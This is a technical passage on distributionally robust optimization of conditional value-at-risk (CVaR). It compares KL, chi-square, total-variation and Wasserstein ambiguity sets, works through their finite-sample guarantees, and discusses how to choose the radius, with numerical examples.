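The combined effect is easiest to calculate for a ball whose only constraint is that each qᵢ is at most (1 + δ)/N, which Gotoh and colleagues call a budgeted set. The two caps multiply, so the final weights can be any set in which no weight exceeds (1 + δ)/(αN). The worst-case CVaR at level α is therefore the ordinary empirical CVaR at level α/(1 + δ). With δ = 1, the worst-case CVaR at 10% is the empirical CVaR at 5%, which is 12 in the running example.

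Making CVaR robust in this way amounts to averaging a smaller, more extreme part of the same sample's tail. The estimate rises, but it uses αN/(1 + δ) observations instead of αN, so it is also noisier.

### The dual formula

For KL and chi-square, the worst case again requires a dual problem. As with a Wasserstein ball, the first step is to move the minimum over t outside the maximum over distributions. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (Deo, 2025) states this exchange for both kinds of ball. The inner problem is then to maximize the expectation of the excess fᵢ = (ℓᵢ − t)₊.

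For KL, a classical result of Donsker and Varadhan bounds that expectation. For any price λ > 0,

E_Q[f] ≤ λ · KL(Q) + λ log( (1/N) Σ exp(fᵢ/λ) )

Inside the ball KL(Q) is at most δ, so putting δ in its place gives an upper bound that covers every distribution in the ball. The lowest of these bounds equals the worst case, although in some cases the formula only approaches it as λ falls to zero. Hence

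worst-case CVaR(x) = min over t and λ > 0 of { t + (1/α) · [ λδ + λ log( (1/N) Σ exp((ℓᵢ − t)₊/λ) ) ] }

The worst-case probabilities are proportional to exp(fᵢ/λ). The probabilities of observations with losses below the threshold t all shrink by the same factor, and above t the weight grows exponentially with how far the loss exceeds t.

For chi-square, note that the average of (N·qᵢ)² is at most 1 + δ inside the ball. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives a formula with a square root in place of the exponentials:

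worst-case CVaR(x) = min over t and ν of { t + (1/α) · [ ν + √(1 + δ) · √( (1/N) Σ ((ℓᵢ − t)₊ − ν)₊² ) ] }

Total variation needs no dual. The adversary moves probability δ from small losses to the largest one, so for δ up to α,

worst-case CVaR(x) = (δ/α) · largest loss + (1 − δ/α) · empirical CVaR at tail share α − δ

In the running example with δ = 0.02, the tail share is 8% and the empirical CVaR over that tail is 10.5, which gives 0.2 · 12 + 0.8 · 10.5 = 10.8.

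All three problems are convex in x when the loss is. They also require less than their Wasserstein counterparts, because they use only the N numbers ℓ(x, ξᵢ). They need no norm on the data, no division of the loss into concave pieces and no limit on how fast the loss grows. A squared loss, which has an infinite worst case over an order-1 Wasserstein ball, has a finite one here.

### What a small radius adds

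The Wasserstein penalty depends on how sensitive the loss is to the data. A divergence penalty depends on how spread out the observed losses are. For chi-square, the reweighting changes the average excess by

(1/N) Σ (N·qᵢ − 1)(fᵢ − average f)

By Cauchy-Schwarz, an adversary restricted to a chi-square ball of radius δ can raise the average excess by at most √δ times the standard deviation of the excess. The adversary reaches this limit by changing each weight in proportion to fᵢ − average f, where fᵢ is the excess of sample i, as long as no weight becomes negative. For small changes in the weights, KL is about half of chi-square, so a KL ball of the same radius allows an increase about √2 times as large.

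Earlier work established this for expected costs. Lam derived a closely related expansion for KL, and Duchi and Namkoong showed that the robust problem is almost the same as adding a variance penalty to the sample average. Gotoh and colleagues extend the idea to worst-case CVaR and to other sets. They call each penalty the worst-case sensitivity of CVaR, which is the rate at which CVaR rises as the adversary begins to alter the sample. The table gives their results in the notation used here, for samples in which αN is not a whole number.

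| Set around the sample | What a small radius adds to the empirical CVaR |
|---|---|
| KL | √(2δ) · standard deviation of (loss − VaR)₊ / α |
| Chi-square | √δ · standard deviation of (loss − VaR)₊ / α |
| Total variation | δ · (largest loss − VaR) / α |
| Each probability at most (1 + δ)/N | δ · (CVaR − VaR) |
| A share 1 − δ of the sample mixed with a share δ of weights capped at 1/(aN) | (δ/α) · (CVaR of the excess at tail share a − average excess) |

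The square root appears because, near the original weights, a relative change of size s produces a KL or chi-square divergence of about s². A radius of δ therefore allows a relative change of about √δ, so even a very small radius has a noticeable effect.

The standard error of the empirical CVaR is the standard deviation of (loss − VaR)₊ divided by α√N. With a KL radius of 1.645²/(2N), or about 2.71/(2N), the standard-deviation term therefore adds 1.645 estimated standard errors to the empirical CVaR, which gives the usual one-sided 95% upper confidence limit. The robust problem applies this correction to every decision before comparing them, so a decision with a noisier tail needs a lower empirical CVaR to be chosen. This addresses the optimizer's curse directly, provided that the noisy tails can be identified from the sample.

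The penalty can also change decisions that an order-1 Wasserstein ball does not. Gotoh and colleagues simulated 100 demands for a newsvendor who minimises expected cost. Solving the sample problem gave an order of 24 units. A chi-square ball with a large radius raised the order to 44, which shortened the upper tail of the costs, whereas the order-1 Wasserstein ball left it at 24 over a wide range of radii. The budgeted set lowered the order to 18 and lengthened the upper tail. For an expected cost, the budgeted set's small-radius penalty is the mean minus the smallest cost, so it favours decisions with fewer very low costs rather than fewer very high ones. For CVaR, the corresponding penalty is CVaR − VaR, which measures the bad tail, so this perverse effect should not arise.

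Their other experiment minimises CVaR at α = 10% over 30 industry stock indices, with 1,082 months of returns and weights that need only sum to one. The portfolio with the lowest empirical CVaR had a long upper tail of losses. They then solved the robust problem with total variation, the budgeted set and chi-square, each over a range of radii. Total variation gave the best trade-off between CVaR and the distance from VaR to the largest loss, and the budgeted set gave the best trade-off between CVaR and the distance from VaR to CVaR. Chi-square fell between them on both trade-offs.

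They compared two of these portfolios, with radii chosen so that both had an empirical CVaR of about 5.91. One came from a total-variation ball that lets the adversary move 0.2% of the probability, about two months' worth. The other came from a ball that allows each month at most 1.15 times its original probability, which by the rule above means minimising the empirical CVaR at 8.7% instead of 10%. Both portfolios had a shorter tail than the sample solution by either measure, and the total-variation portfolio reduced the distance to the largest loss more.

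These comparisons use the same 1,082 months that produced the portfolios. They show that the choice of set affects the tail of the sample, but not that the improvement would persist on new data. The total-variation result is the most doubtful because its penalty depends on a single worst month. The standard deviation and the tail average rest on more data, since the tail contains 108 months.

### No loss above the largest one observed

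Reweighting can make a large loss more probable but not larger, so the worst-case CVaR over the KL, chi-square or restricted total-variation ball never exceeds the largest loss in the sample. The dual formulas give the same limit for any radius, because setting t equal to the largest loss makes every excess zero and leaves only t.

CVaR reaches this limit at a much smaller radius than the mean does. To raise the mean to the largest loss, the adversary must put all the probability on that one observation, which in a sample of twenty requires a KL radius of log 20, or about 3. To raise the CVaR at α = 10% to the same level, the adversary needs to put only 10% there. The observation already has 5%, so the adversary has to move only another 5%, which requires a radius of 0.021. The table gives the worst-case CVaR in the running example as the radius grows.

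| Radius δ | KL | Chi-square | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.005 | 10.93 | 10.62 | 10.20 |
| 0.01 | 11.35 | 10.87 | 10.40 |
| 0.02 | 11.96 | 11.23 | 10.80 |
| 0.05 | 12 | 11.95 | 12 |
| 0.10 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

At N = 20, the usual KL radius for 95% cover, 2.71/(2N), is 0.068, more than three times what the adversary needs to reach 12, the highest value the ball allows. The small-radius formula would put the upper limit at 13.2, so the ball falls 1.2 short of the intended margin. Any t from 6 to 8 minimises the sample formula here, and the 13.2 figure uses t = 8 because it gives the smallest penalty.

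This problem arises when there are few observations in the tail, even if the sample is large. When α is small, the largest observation needs αN times its original probability to fill the tail, which takes a KL divergence of about (k log k − k + 1)/N, where k = αN. This equals the standard radius, 2.71/(2N), when k is about 3. An analyst who uses that radius with fewer than three observations in the tail is therefore minimising the largest observed loss, which depends on even fewer observations than the empirical CVaR does.

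The portfolios that Lim and colleagues simulated from 50 months of data are an extreme case because their empirical CVaR was already the loss in the worst month. No reweighting of those months could raise it, so a divergence ball of any radius would have returned the same portfolios with the same certificates. In the normal market, those certificates were always too low.

For a fixed decision with exponentially distributed losses, no radius can make the certificate 95% reliable until the tail holds about eight observations. A single loss exceeds the true CVaR with probability α/e, so all N losses fall below it with probability of about exp(−αN/e), and in those samples every divergence ball gives a certificate that is too low. With twenty losses and α = 10%, this happens in 47% of samples. For a pure power tail with γ = 2.5, the tail must hold nearly eleven observations. These are minimum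 requirements, and searching over decisions makes a low certificate more likely because the search favours decisions whose largest observed loss happens to be small.

When the sample misses decision B's rare loss of 1,000, all of B's observed losses are zero. Reweighting them cannot change that, so B's worst-case CVaR over the divergence ball is zero at every radius, and the analyst chooses B over decision A, which has a certain loss of 5. The Wasserstein ball could at least provide a valid certificate for B.

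The standard-deviation penalty fails here for the same reason. B's observed losses have no spread, so its estimated standard error is zero. A divergence ball protects against a tail whose noise is visible in the sample, but B's tail is dangerous because none of its losses appear in the sample.

### A continuous distribution is never in the ball

The cap reflects a more basic limitation, which is that every distribution in a KL or chi-square ball puts all its probability on the N observed points. A continuous distribution gives those points a total probability of zero, so its divergence from the sample is infinite. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn conclude that a KL ball around the sample has probability zero of containing a continuous true distribution. Enlarging the ball or collecting more data does not change this. Total variation has the same problem, because a continuous distribution is at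 distance 1 from any sample, the largest distance possible.

The simplest argument for robust certificates is that if a set contains the true distribution, the worst-case risk over that set is at least the true risk. This argument doesn't apply when the data are continuous, because the true distribution lies outside the divergence ball. The ball's worst-case risk can still exceed the true risk and so give a valid bound, but showing this requires a different proof.

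### Reversing the divergence

KL is not symmetric, and the difference matters for losses that the sample missed. The ball described so far limits KL(Q, P̂), where P̂ is the empirical distribution. Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *From Data to Decisions*, limit KL(P̂, Q) instead:

KL(P̂, Q) = (1/N) Σ log( 1/(N·qᵢ) )

This quantity is finite whenever Q gives every observed outcome positive probability, even if Q also gives probability to outcomes that never occurred. Van Parys and colleagues point out that the true distribution must give positive probability to every observed outcome, but can also do so for outcomes absent from a finite sample. The usual direction excludes distributions that give probability to unobserved outcomes, although they could easily have produced the data.

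The reversed divergence measures how well a distribution explains the sample. If Q gives probability u to an unseen loss and scales the observed probabilities by 1 − u, the divergence is −log(1 − u), so a radius δ allows u up to 1 − e^(−δ). In the running example with δ = 0.068, this is about 6.5%. A loss with that probability would be absent from twenty independent draws about 26% of the time, so its absence from the sample is weak evidence against it.

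Suppose the analyst also knows that no loss can exceed 20. The adversary puts 6.5% of the probability on a loss of 20, and the rest of the 10% tail is at 12. The worst-case CVaR is then 12 + 8 · 0.065/0.1, or about 17.2, compared with 12 for the usual KL ball.

The bound on losses is essential. KL has no notion of distance, so putting probability on a loss of 13 costs no more than putting it on 13,000. *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions* (2022) gives a dual formula for expected costs in which one variable must be at least as large as the largest possible loss. Minimising out its other variable and writing M for the largest possible excess leaves

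worst-case expectation of f = min over ν ≥ M of { ν − e^(−δ) · [ product of (ν − fᵢ) ]^(1/N) }

When f is the excess over t, dividing this worst-case expectation by α, adding t and minimising over t gives the worst-case CVaR. It grows without limit as M does. In the running example, raising the assumed bound M from 20 to 50 raises the worst-case CVaR from 17.2 to 36.9 on the same data. A Wasserstein ball limits large unseen losses by their distance from the sample, whereas the reversed KL ball requires the analyst to specify how large they can be.

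Where such a bound exists, the reversed ball can correct the choice between A and B. Suppose the analyst knows that A's loss is fixed at 5 and that B's loss is either zero or 1,000. If a thousand observed outcomes include no large loss, the radius 2.71/(2N) allows a probability of up to 0.135% for the loss of 1,000. B's worst-case CVaR is then about 135 and A's is 5, so the analyst chooses A. With the same knowledge and radius, the usual direction gives B a worst-case CVaR of zero.

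Van Parys and colleagues gave a general argument for this direction. They considered every way of estimating a decision's expected cost that is a continuous function of the empirical distribution, without assuming that the estimate should come from a worst case. They required the probability of underestimating the true cost to fall exponentially with the sample size, at a chosen rate r or faster, whatever the true distribution. Among all the estimates that satisfy this, the worst case over the reversed KL ball of radius r is the lowest for every decision and every sample.

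The theorem covers expected costs with finitely many possible outcomes. Its proof appears to need only that the cost varies continuously with the probabilities, which is also true of CVaR with finitely many outcomes, so the theorem seems to extend to CVaR. Continuous data are a more serious obstacle. The theorem also concerns the rate at which failures become rare in large samples, so it is less informative about a tail with two or three observations.

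Van Parys and colleagues find that, for small radii, the added caution is proportional to √r times the standard deviation of the observed costs, as in the usual direction. The allowance for unseen losses is proportional to r, so it is negligible when the radius is very small. But it matters when the unseen losses could be large or, for CVaR, when α is small, because the effect of the probability placed on those losses is divided by α.

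### Smoothing the centre

Another remedy is to centre the ball on a continuous distribution instead of the empirical one, for example by spreading each observation's probability over a small interval. The reweighted distributions are then continuous too, so the ball can contain the true distribution. How much this helps the tail depends on how the probability is spread. If each loss in the running example is spread from 1 below it to 1 above it, the cap rises only from 12 to 13. Spreading each loss with a normal distribution removes the cap, but everything beyond the largest observation then reflects the chosen width and shape rather than the data.

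*Smoothed $f$-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* builds the smoothing into the divergence by combining KL with either the Wasserstein distance or the Lévy-Prokhorov distance. Two distributions are within ε in the Lévy-Prokhorov distance if one can be turned into the other by moving at most a share ε of the probability farther than ε. The combination extends the optimality result of Van Parys and colleagues to continuous distributions. Deo takes a third approach and centres the ball on a tail law fitted to the largest observations, so that the fitted law determines the losses beyond the sample.

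## What do the finite-sample guarantees promise?

A finite-sample guarantee can promise a valid certificate, with reliability at least 1 − η, or a near-optimal decision, whose true CVaR is close to the lowest achievable. The first does not ensure the second, because a very large radius makes the certificate valid but may lead to a poor decision.

Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, links the two for expected losses, and the argument carries over to CVaR. Let x* be the decision with the lowest true CVaR. The certificate Ĵ is the smallest worst-case CVaR over all decisions, so it is no larger than the worst-case CVaR of x*. If an order-1 certificate is valid, then

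true CVaR(x̂) − true CVaR(x*) ≤ (ε/α)·L(x*) + [ empirical CVaR(x*) − true CVaR(x*) ]

Both terms on the right concern only the best decision, x*. The corresponding bound for the ordinary sample solution, x̂, includes the amount by which the sample understates the risk of x̂, and the optimizer's curse enters the bound through this amount. The robust problem replaces it with a penalty on x*.

The bound can still be very loose. In the example of decisions A and B, with ε = 0.5 and α = 1%, the analyst usually picks B, whose true CVaR is 50, over A, whose true CVaR is 5. The excess of 45 is within the bound of 50, so both guarantees hold even though B's CVaR is ten times A's.

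### A ball large enough to contain the true distribution

The most direct way to guarantee the certificate is to choose a radius at which the ball probably contains the true distribution P. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn do this with a bound that Fournier and Guillin proved in 2015. It assumes light tails, meaning that E[exp(‖ξ‖ᵃ)] is finite for some a > 1. If the data have m dimensions, with m ≠ 2, the probability that the order-1 distance between P and the empirical distribution is at least ε is no more than

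- c₁ · exp(−c₂ N ε^max(m, 2)) when ε ≤ 1
- c₁ · exp(−c₂ N εᵃ) when ε > 1

The constants c₁ and c₂ depend only on a, on m and on the value of E[exp(‖ξ‖ᵃ)]. Setting the bound equal to η and solving for ε gives the theoretical radius, which for large enough N is

ε_N(η) = ( log(c₁/η) / (c₂N) )^(1/max(m, 2))

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's Theorem 3.5 states that the certificate at this radius has reliability at least 1 − η, because the ball contains P with at least that probability. When it does, the true risk of x̂ is at most its worst-case risk over the ball, which is Ĵ. They state the theorem for expected costs, but this argument uses nothing specific to expectations, so the theorem also holds for CVaR. *Distributionally Robust Data-Driven Predictive Control for Stochastic LTI Systems* (2026) uses the same argument to guarantee a CVaR constraint on a controlled system, and warns that the radius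 may be overly conservative in practice.

The same event, that P is in the ball, also bounds the loss from choosing x̂ over x*. It implies that the empirical CVaR of x* exceeds its true CVaR by at most (ε/α)·L(x*), so the true CVaR of x̂ is within 2(ε/α)·L(x*) of the best. For expected costs that grow at most linearly in the data, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove that the certificate converges to the best achievable cost as N grows, if η falls fast enough while the radius still goes to zero, for example with η = exp(−√N).

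### The curse of dimensionality

In m > 2 dimensions, the radius shrinks as N^(−1/m), so halving it takes 2ᵐ times as many samples, or 1,024 times as many in ten dimensions. Raising the confidence level requires far less extra data. If c₁ = 1, reducing η from 5% to 0.1% enlarges the ten-dimensional radius by only 9% for the same N.

The order-1 penalty is proportional to ε/α, so keeping it constant while α falls from 10% to 5% requires halving the radius ε, which takes 1,024 times as many samples.

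A better proof could not remove this dependence on dimension, because the empirical distribution really is that far from the true one. Suppose that the losses on ten assets are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and that there are a thousand observations. Any plan that turns the true distribution into the sample must move each point at least as far as the nearest observation. A ten-dimensional ball of radius r has volume 2.55·r¹⁰, so a thousand such balls around the observations cover at most 2,550·r¹⁰ of the cube. The average distance to the nearest observation is therefore at least 0.41, whatever the sample. A ball around the empirical distribution needs at least that radius to contain the true distribution.

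Even if the analyst knows that every loss lies between 0 and 1, the certificate at this radius is valid but gives no reason to prefer one long-only portfolio to another. At α = 5%, the adversary needs a radius of at most 0.05·√10, or about 0.16, to move the whole tail from one corner of the cube to the opposite one. The worst-case CVaR of every long-only portfolio is therefore 1, the largest possible loss, whereas equal weights have a true CVaR of about 0.69. A radius below 0.16 would take at least 15 million observations.

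Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give three reasons why their radius is larger than necessary. The computable values of c₁ and c₂ are too conservative, the certificate can hold even when P lies outside the ball, and the formula does not use the data. They recommend setting the radius by resampling or cross-validation instead. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) still uses the theoretical radius as its classical baseline.

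### Light tails, finite moments and independence

The light-tail condition excludes many of the losses that lead people to use CVaR. Normally distributed data satisfy it with any a between 1 and 2. Exponentially distributed losses violate it because ξᵃ eventually outgrows any multiple of ξ when a > 1, and losses with power-law tails violate it by a wider margin. Of the three markets that Lim and colleagues simulated, only the one without shocks satisfies the condition.

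Weaker bounds need only finite moments. In one dimension, the order-1 distance is the area between the true and empirical distribution functions, F and F̂. At each loss v, the average gap between them is at most √(F(v)(1 − F(v))/N). The average distance is therefore at most J/√N, where J is the integral of √(F(1 − F)), which is finite for a power tail with γ > 2. Replacing one observation changes the distance by at most 1/N times the size of the replacement, so the variance of the distance is at most σ²/N, where σ is the standard deviation of the losses. By Chebyshev's inequality, the ball contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − η if

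ε = ( J + σ/√η ) / √N

The rate is the same as with light tails, but the term in η grows as 1/√η instead of √log(1/η), so reducing η from 5% to 0.1% makes it seven times larger. For γ between 1 and 2, the variance is infinite and the average distance shrinks only as N^(−(1 − 1/γ)). At γ = 1.5, that is N^(−1/3), and halving the distance takes eight times as many samples. With three or more dimensions and finite variance, Fournier and Guillin's bounds on the average distance still shrink only as N^(−1/m), so dimension slows convergence more than the tail does.

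Heavy tails cause less trouble once the distance between distributions is bounded. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) shows that CVaR remains stable in Wasserstein distance under finite moments when the loss varies regularly with the data. Total variation gives weaker control, since even with finite variance, changing a small share u of the probability can change CVaR by an amount of order √u.

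Heavy tails also make the true distribution fall outside the ball in cases where the certificate is still safe. One very large loss in the sample pushes the empirical distribution far from the true one, but it also raises the certificate. Understatement is the error that matters, and its probability is easier to bound. Fix a decision and a threshold t, and let f = (ℓ − t)₊. Because f is never negative, the probability that its sample average falls short of its mean by s or more is at most exp(−N s² / (2·E[f²])). This bound requires only finite variance, so it covers power tails with γ > 2. A certificate would need such a bound to hold for all decisions and thresholds simultaneously.

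All these theorems also assume that the observations are independent draws from one distribution. Losses in markets and physical systems often arrive in clusters. If each shock lasts five days and causes the same loss each day, 250 days contain only 50 independent observations. When the radius shrinks as N^(−1/2), using N = 250 instead of N = 50 makes it too small by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. Data that a policy collects while acting are even less independent and need guarantees that hold over many steps.

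### One dimension for each decision

The certificate holds if the worst-case CVaR of each decision is at least its true CVaR, which is a much weaker condition than estimating the m-dimensional distribution P accurately. The CVaR of a portfolio x depends only on the distribution of its loss. Because that loss is linear in the returns, a ball of radius ε on the distribution of returns reduces exactly to a one-dimensional ball of radius ε‖x‖∗ on the distribution of the loss.

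Wu and colleagues build their bound on this reduction. At order 1, a one-dimensional ball needs a radius of order N^(−1/2), whatever the number of assets. Dividing that radius by the smallest value of ‖x‖∗ makes the ball large enough for any single decision. The argument requires light tails and a set of decisions that is bounded and stays away from zero. Portfolio weights that sum to one cannot all approach zero, but the smallest ‖x‖∗ can depend on the number of assets. If distance is the sum of absolute changes, equal weights over m assets give ‖x‖∗ = 1/m, so dividing by it multiplies the radius by m.

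For each fixed decision, this result's bound holds with probability 1 − η. Wu and colleagues also apply the result directly to x̂, but it doesn't cover x̂ because the analyst picks x̂ using the same sample. If there are a hundred decisions with independent errors, and each bound has a 5% chance of failing, at least one bound fails in 99.4% of samples. Searching for a low certificate then favours the decisions whose bounds failed.

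Their Theorem 3 fixes this by covering all decisions at once. It applies the one-dimensional bound to every point on a finite grid of decisions with spacing 1/N, using η divided by the number of points, and adds a small allowance for decisions between grid points. The logarithm of the number of points is at most about m·log N, so the radius is of order √(m·log N / N). The dimension m is now a factor instead of appearing in the exponent. With ten assets and a thousand observations, halving the radius takes a little under five times as many samples, compared with 1,024 times before.

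The allowance between grid points depends on α. CVaR changes by at most 1/α times the average change in the loss, so at order 1 the allowance is

(1/(αN)) · [ 2·E‖ξ‖ + standard deviation of ‖ξ‖ + ε ]

With αN = 10, this term is at least a fifth of the average size of a data point. Wu and colleagues describe it as order 1/N, which is right for fixed α, but it is negligible only when the tail contains many observations. The guarantee then holds for all decisions with probability at least 1 − η − 1/N.

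Wu and colleagues state the N^(−1/2) radius for every order, but their one-dimensional bound cannot hold as written for orders above 1. Suppose a loss is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The share of ones in the sample typically differs from one half by about 1/(2√N), and that much probability must move a distance of 1. The order-1 distance is therefore about 1/(2√N), while the order-2 distance is the square root of this and shrinks only as N^(−1/4). An N^(−1/2) radius may still be enough for an order-2 certificate, but that would need a different proof.

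### What 1/α does to the constant

Gao reaches the N^(−1/2) rate without requiring the loss to be linear. At order 1, he assumes that the loss is Lipschitz and that E[exp(a‖ξ‖²)] is finite for some a > 0. The second condition, called sub-Gaussian tails, is stricter than the one behind the theoretical radius. It is equivalent to bounding the order-1 distance from P to any distribution Q by √(τ·KL(Q, P)) for some constant τ. This bound implies that, for a single loss function with Lipschitz constant L, the true mean exceeds the sample mean by more than L·√(τ·log(1/η)/N) with probability at most η. That margin equals the penalty of an order-1 ball with radius √(τ·log(1/η)/N).

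Gao's theorem covers expected losses. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula turns CVaR into an expected loss with t as one more decision variable, so the theorem should extend to CVaR if t stays within a bounded range. Gao handles a similar unbounded variable in mean-variance portfolios by showing that, with high probability, some optimal solution lies in a bounded set. In the CVaR version, the loss has Lipschitz constant L/α, which multiplies the margin by 1/α.

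For normal losses with standard deviation σ, τ equals 2σ². With a thousand observations, α = 1%, η = 5%, one fixed decision and t fixed at the VaR, the radius is 0.077σ, and dividing by α gives a margin of 7.7σ. The true CVaR is 2.7σ, and the usual 95% margin of 1.645 standard errors is 0.24σ. The guaranteed margin shrinks at the right rate in N but is 32 times too large.

The excess over the threshold is flat for 99% of outcomes, but the order-1 bound applies its steepest slope, the Lipschitz constant, everywhere. Gao's order-2 inequality instead uses the root mean square of the slope, which is 1/√α. For the same normal losses, it gives the same radius and a margin of 0.77σ, about three times the usual one. However, his order-2 results for many decisions assume a smooth loss, and the CVaR formula has a kink at t.

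For some problems, Gao also removes the factor √m. In linear prediction with bounded Euclidean weights, his radius depends on the data only through a and log E[exp(a‖ξ‖²)], where ξ stands for the inputs. He calls this dimension-independent, which is accurate if the overall size of the inputs stays bounded as inputs are added. With m independent inputs of equal variance, the logarithm grows in proportion to m, so the radius again includes a factor of √m.

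### Bounds with no remainder

The guarantees of Gao and of Wu and colleagues allow the true risk to exceed the certificate by a small remainder. Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023) remove this remainder in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*. They use the Wasserstein distance of order 2 and assume that the data lie in a bounded convex set and that the losses are twice differentiable, with bounded, Lipschitz derivatives.

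Their proof uses the dual problem. They first show that the optimal multiplier λ on the transport constraint stays above some positive level with high probability. For λ above that level, they bound the gap between the dual objectives for the sample and for the true distribution P, and this gap acts like a small reduction in the radius. The worst case around the sample is therefore at least the worst case around P at a slightly smaller radius, which is at least the true risk. A matching upper bound shows that the certificate is not much higher than a worst case around P.

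The radius must be at least of order N^(−1/2) and below about half the critical radius at which the adversary can move all the probability to the point with the largest loss. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) notes that most such bounds require a radius that shrinks to zero as the sample grows. Azizian and colleagues also allow a fixed radius.

The kink at t puts CVaR outside their theorem. Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, allow kinks but require bounded data, continuous losses and a family of losses that is not too rich. Lipschitz losses with a bounded number of parameters in a bounded range satisfy this last condition. CVaR fits if t stays below the largest possible loss for every decision. Otherwise the excess over t can be zero for all data, which makes the loss constant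 in the data and the critical radius zero. Restricting t keeps the certificate valid, because minimizing over fewer thresholds cannot lower the minimum.

Le and Malick's guarantee requires the radius, measured as a transport cost, to be at least of order N^(−1/2). So ε can shrink as N^(−1/2) at Wasserstein order 1, where cost is distance, but only as N^(−1/4) at order 2, where cost is squared distance.

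The constants in these guarantees are explicit but large. If the bound on the losses, the measure of the family's richness, the minimum price and the critical radius all equal 1, the theorem requires about 2.6 million observations for 95% confidence. The paper estimates the minimum price and critical radius only for linear and logistic regression, so for CVaR the theorem gives a rate but no usable radius.

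The critical radius is also too high a limit for CVaR. Maximizing the expected loss requires moving all the probability to the worst point, but maximizing CVaR requires moving only a share α. This takes at most α times as much transport, so the certificate can become uninformative long before the radius reaches the critical value.

### Divergence balls and empirical likelihood

A KL or chi-square ball around the sample cannot contain a continuous true distribution, but it still gives a valid bound if it contains a reweighted sample whose risk is at least the true risk. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong calibrate such balls with empirical likelihood, a method for building confidence intervals by reweighting a sample. For any proposed mean, it finds the smallest divergence at which some reweighting of the observations has that mean. If the proposed mean is the true one, 2N times the smallest KL divergence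 approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom in large samples. A variable with that distribution exceeds 2.71 with probability 10%, split equally between samples that overstate the risk and samples that understate it. Only the second kind makes the bound fail, so the usual radius for 95% reliability in large samples is 2.71/(2N) for KL or 2.71/N for chi-square.

The same radius works for the optimised decision when one decision is clearly best, because x̂ approaches x* as N grows and the error from the search shrinks faster than the standard error. Gao credits Lam with a calibration that recovers the best statistical guarantee for divergence balls, and Blanchet and co-authors with applying the empirical likelihood principle to Wasserstein balls. They look for the smallest ball that probably contains some distribution under which the truly optimal decision is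 optimal. This gives a radius of order N^(−1/2), but only in the limit as N grows with the dimension fixed.

The simple calibration is unreliable when several decisions have nearly the same CVaR. Suppose ten decisions have the same true CVaR, and their estimates have independent normal errors with the same standard error. The certificate is the lowest of ten 95% upper limits, so it falls below the true CVaR in 40% of samples. Restoring 95% reliability requires a chi-square radius of about 6.6/N, more than twice the radius in the simple calibration.

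The guarantee can fail even for a single decision when few observations fall in the tail. The excess over the threshold is zero for most observations and occasionally large, and samples that understate its mean tend to understate its spread too. For exponential losses, a fixed threshold and a chi-square radius of 2.71/N, the standard correction for skewness gives a failure rate of about 12% with ten tail observations and 7% with a hundred, instead of 5%. Power tails with γ ≤ 3 have no finite skewness, so this correction is unavailable for them. With fewer than about eight tail observations, no radius can give 95% reliability, because the robust estimate cannot exceed the largest observed loss.

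Where the calibration works, its margin depends on α in the same way as the actual sampling error does. For exponential losses, that error is proportional to 1/√(αN), whereas the order-1 margin is proportional to 1/(α√N).

| Approach | Main assumptions, besides independence | Radius | Promise | Dependence on α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, order 1 | Light tails | N^(−1/m) for m > 2 | Valid certificate at any N | Margin ε/α |
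| One-dimensional ball, order 1 | Power tail with γ > 2 | N^(−1/2), with 1/√η for confidence | Valid certificate at any N | Margin ε/α |
| Wu and colleagues, order 1 | Light tails, linear decisions away from zero | √(m·log N / N) | Valid certificate up to a remainder | Margin ε/α, remainder 1/(αN) |
| Gao, order 1 | Sub-Gaussian tails, Lipschitz loss | √(m·log N / N), sometimes without m | Valid certificate up to a remainder, for expected losses | Margin ε/α if extended to CVaR |
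| Azizian and colleagues, order 2 | Bounded data, smooth loss | N^(−1/2) | Valid certificate with no remainder | Does not cover the CVaR kink |
| Le and Malick | Bounded data, continuous loss, large N | N^(−1/2) at order 1, N^(−1/4) at order 2 | Valid certificate with no remainder | Margin up to ε/α at order 1, constants not worked out for CVaR |
| KL or chi-square ball | Finite variance, one clearly best decision | δ of order 1/N | Reliability approaches 1 − η as N grows | Margin 1/√(αN) for exponential losses, unreliable when αN is small |

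## How should the radius be chosen?

The best radius depends on the analyst's aim, because the radius that gives the lowest out-of-sample risk generally differs from the one that makes the certificate hold with a set reliability. The theoretical radius, at which the ball probably contains the true distribution, tends to be much larger than either aim requires, so analysts usually estimate a radius from the data. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (2026) tests robust forecasts of a chosen quantile. For each sample size, it records both the radius with the lowest test loss and the smallest radius whose certificate held in at least 95% of trials.

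### How risk and reliability change with the radius

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn simulated a market in which they could measure both, with ten assets whose yearly returns are normally distributed. Each return is the sum of a shock common to all assets, with mean zero and standard deviation 2%, and an asset-specific part, which for asset i has mean 3i% and standard deviation 2.5i%. Higher-numbered assets therefore earn more on average and vary more. The investor cannot sell short and minimises the mean loss plus ten times the CVaR at α = 20%. With distance measured as the sum of absolute changes in returns, the robust problem adds 51ε times the largest weight to the sample objective. The factor 51 is 1 + 10/0.2, where the mean loss contributes 1 and the CVaR term contributes 10/α.

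Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn drew 200 samples of each size, N = 30, 300 and 3,000, and solved the problem over a range of radii. As the radius grew, the true risk of the robust portfolio fell to a minimum at a critical radius and then rose. Reliability never fell as the radius grew, and it climbed steeply towards 1 near the critical radius. True risk was therefore still falling at radii where the certificate failed noticeably often, and it was rising by the time the certificate almost always held. They saw this pattern in all their simulations but could not prove it.

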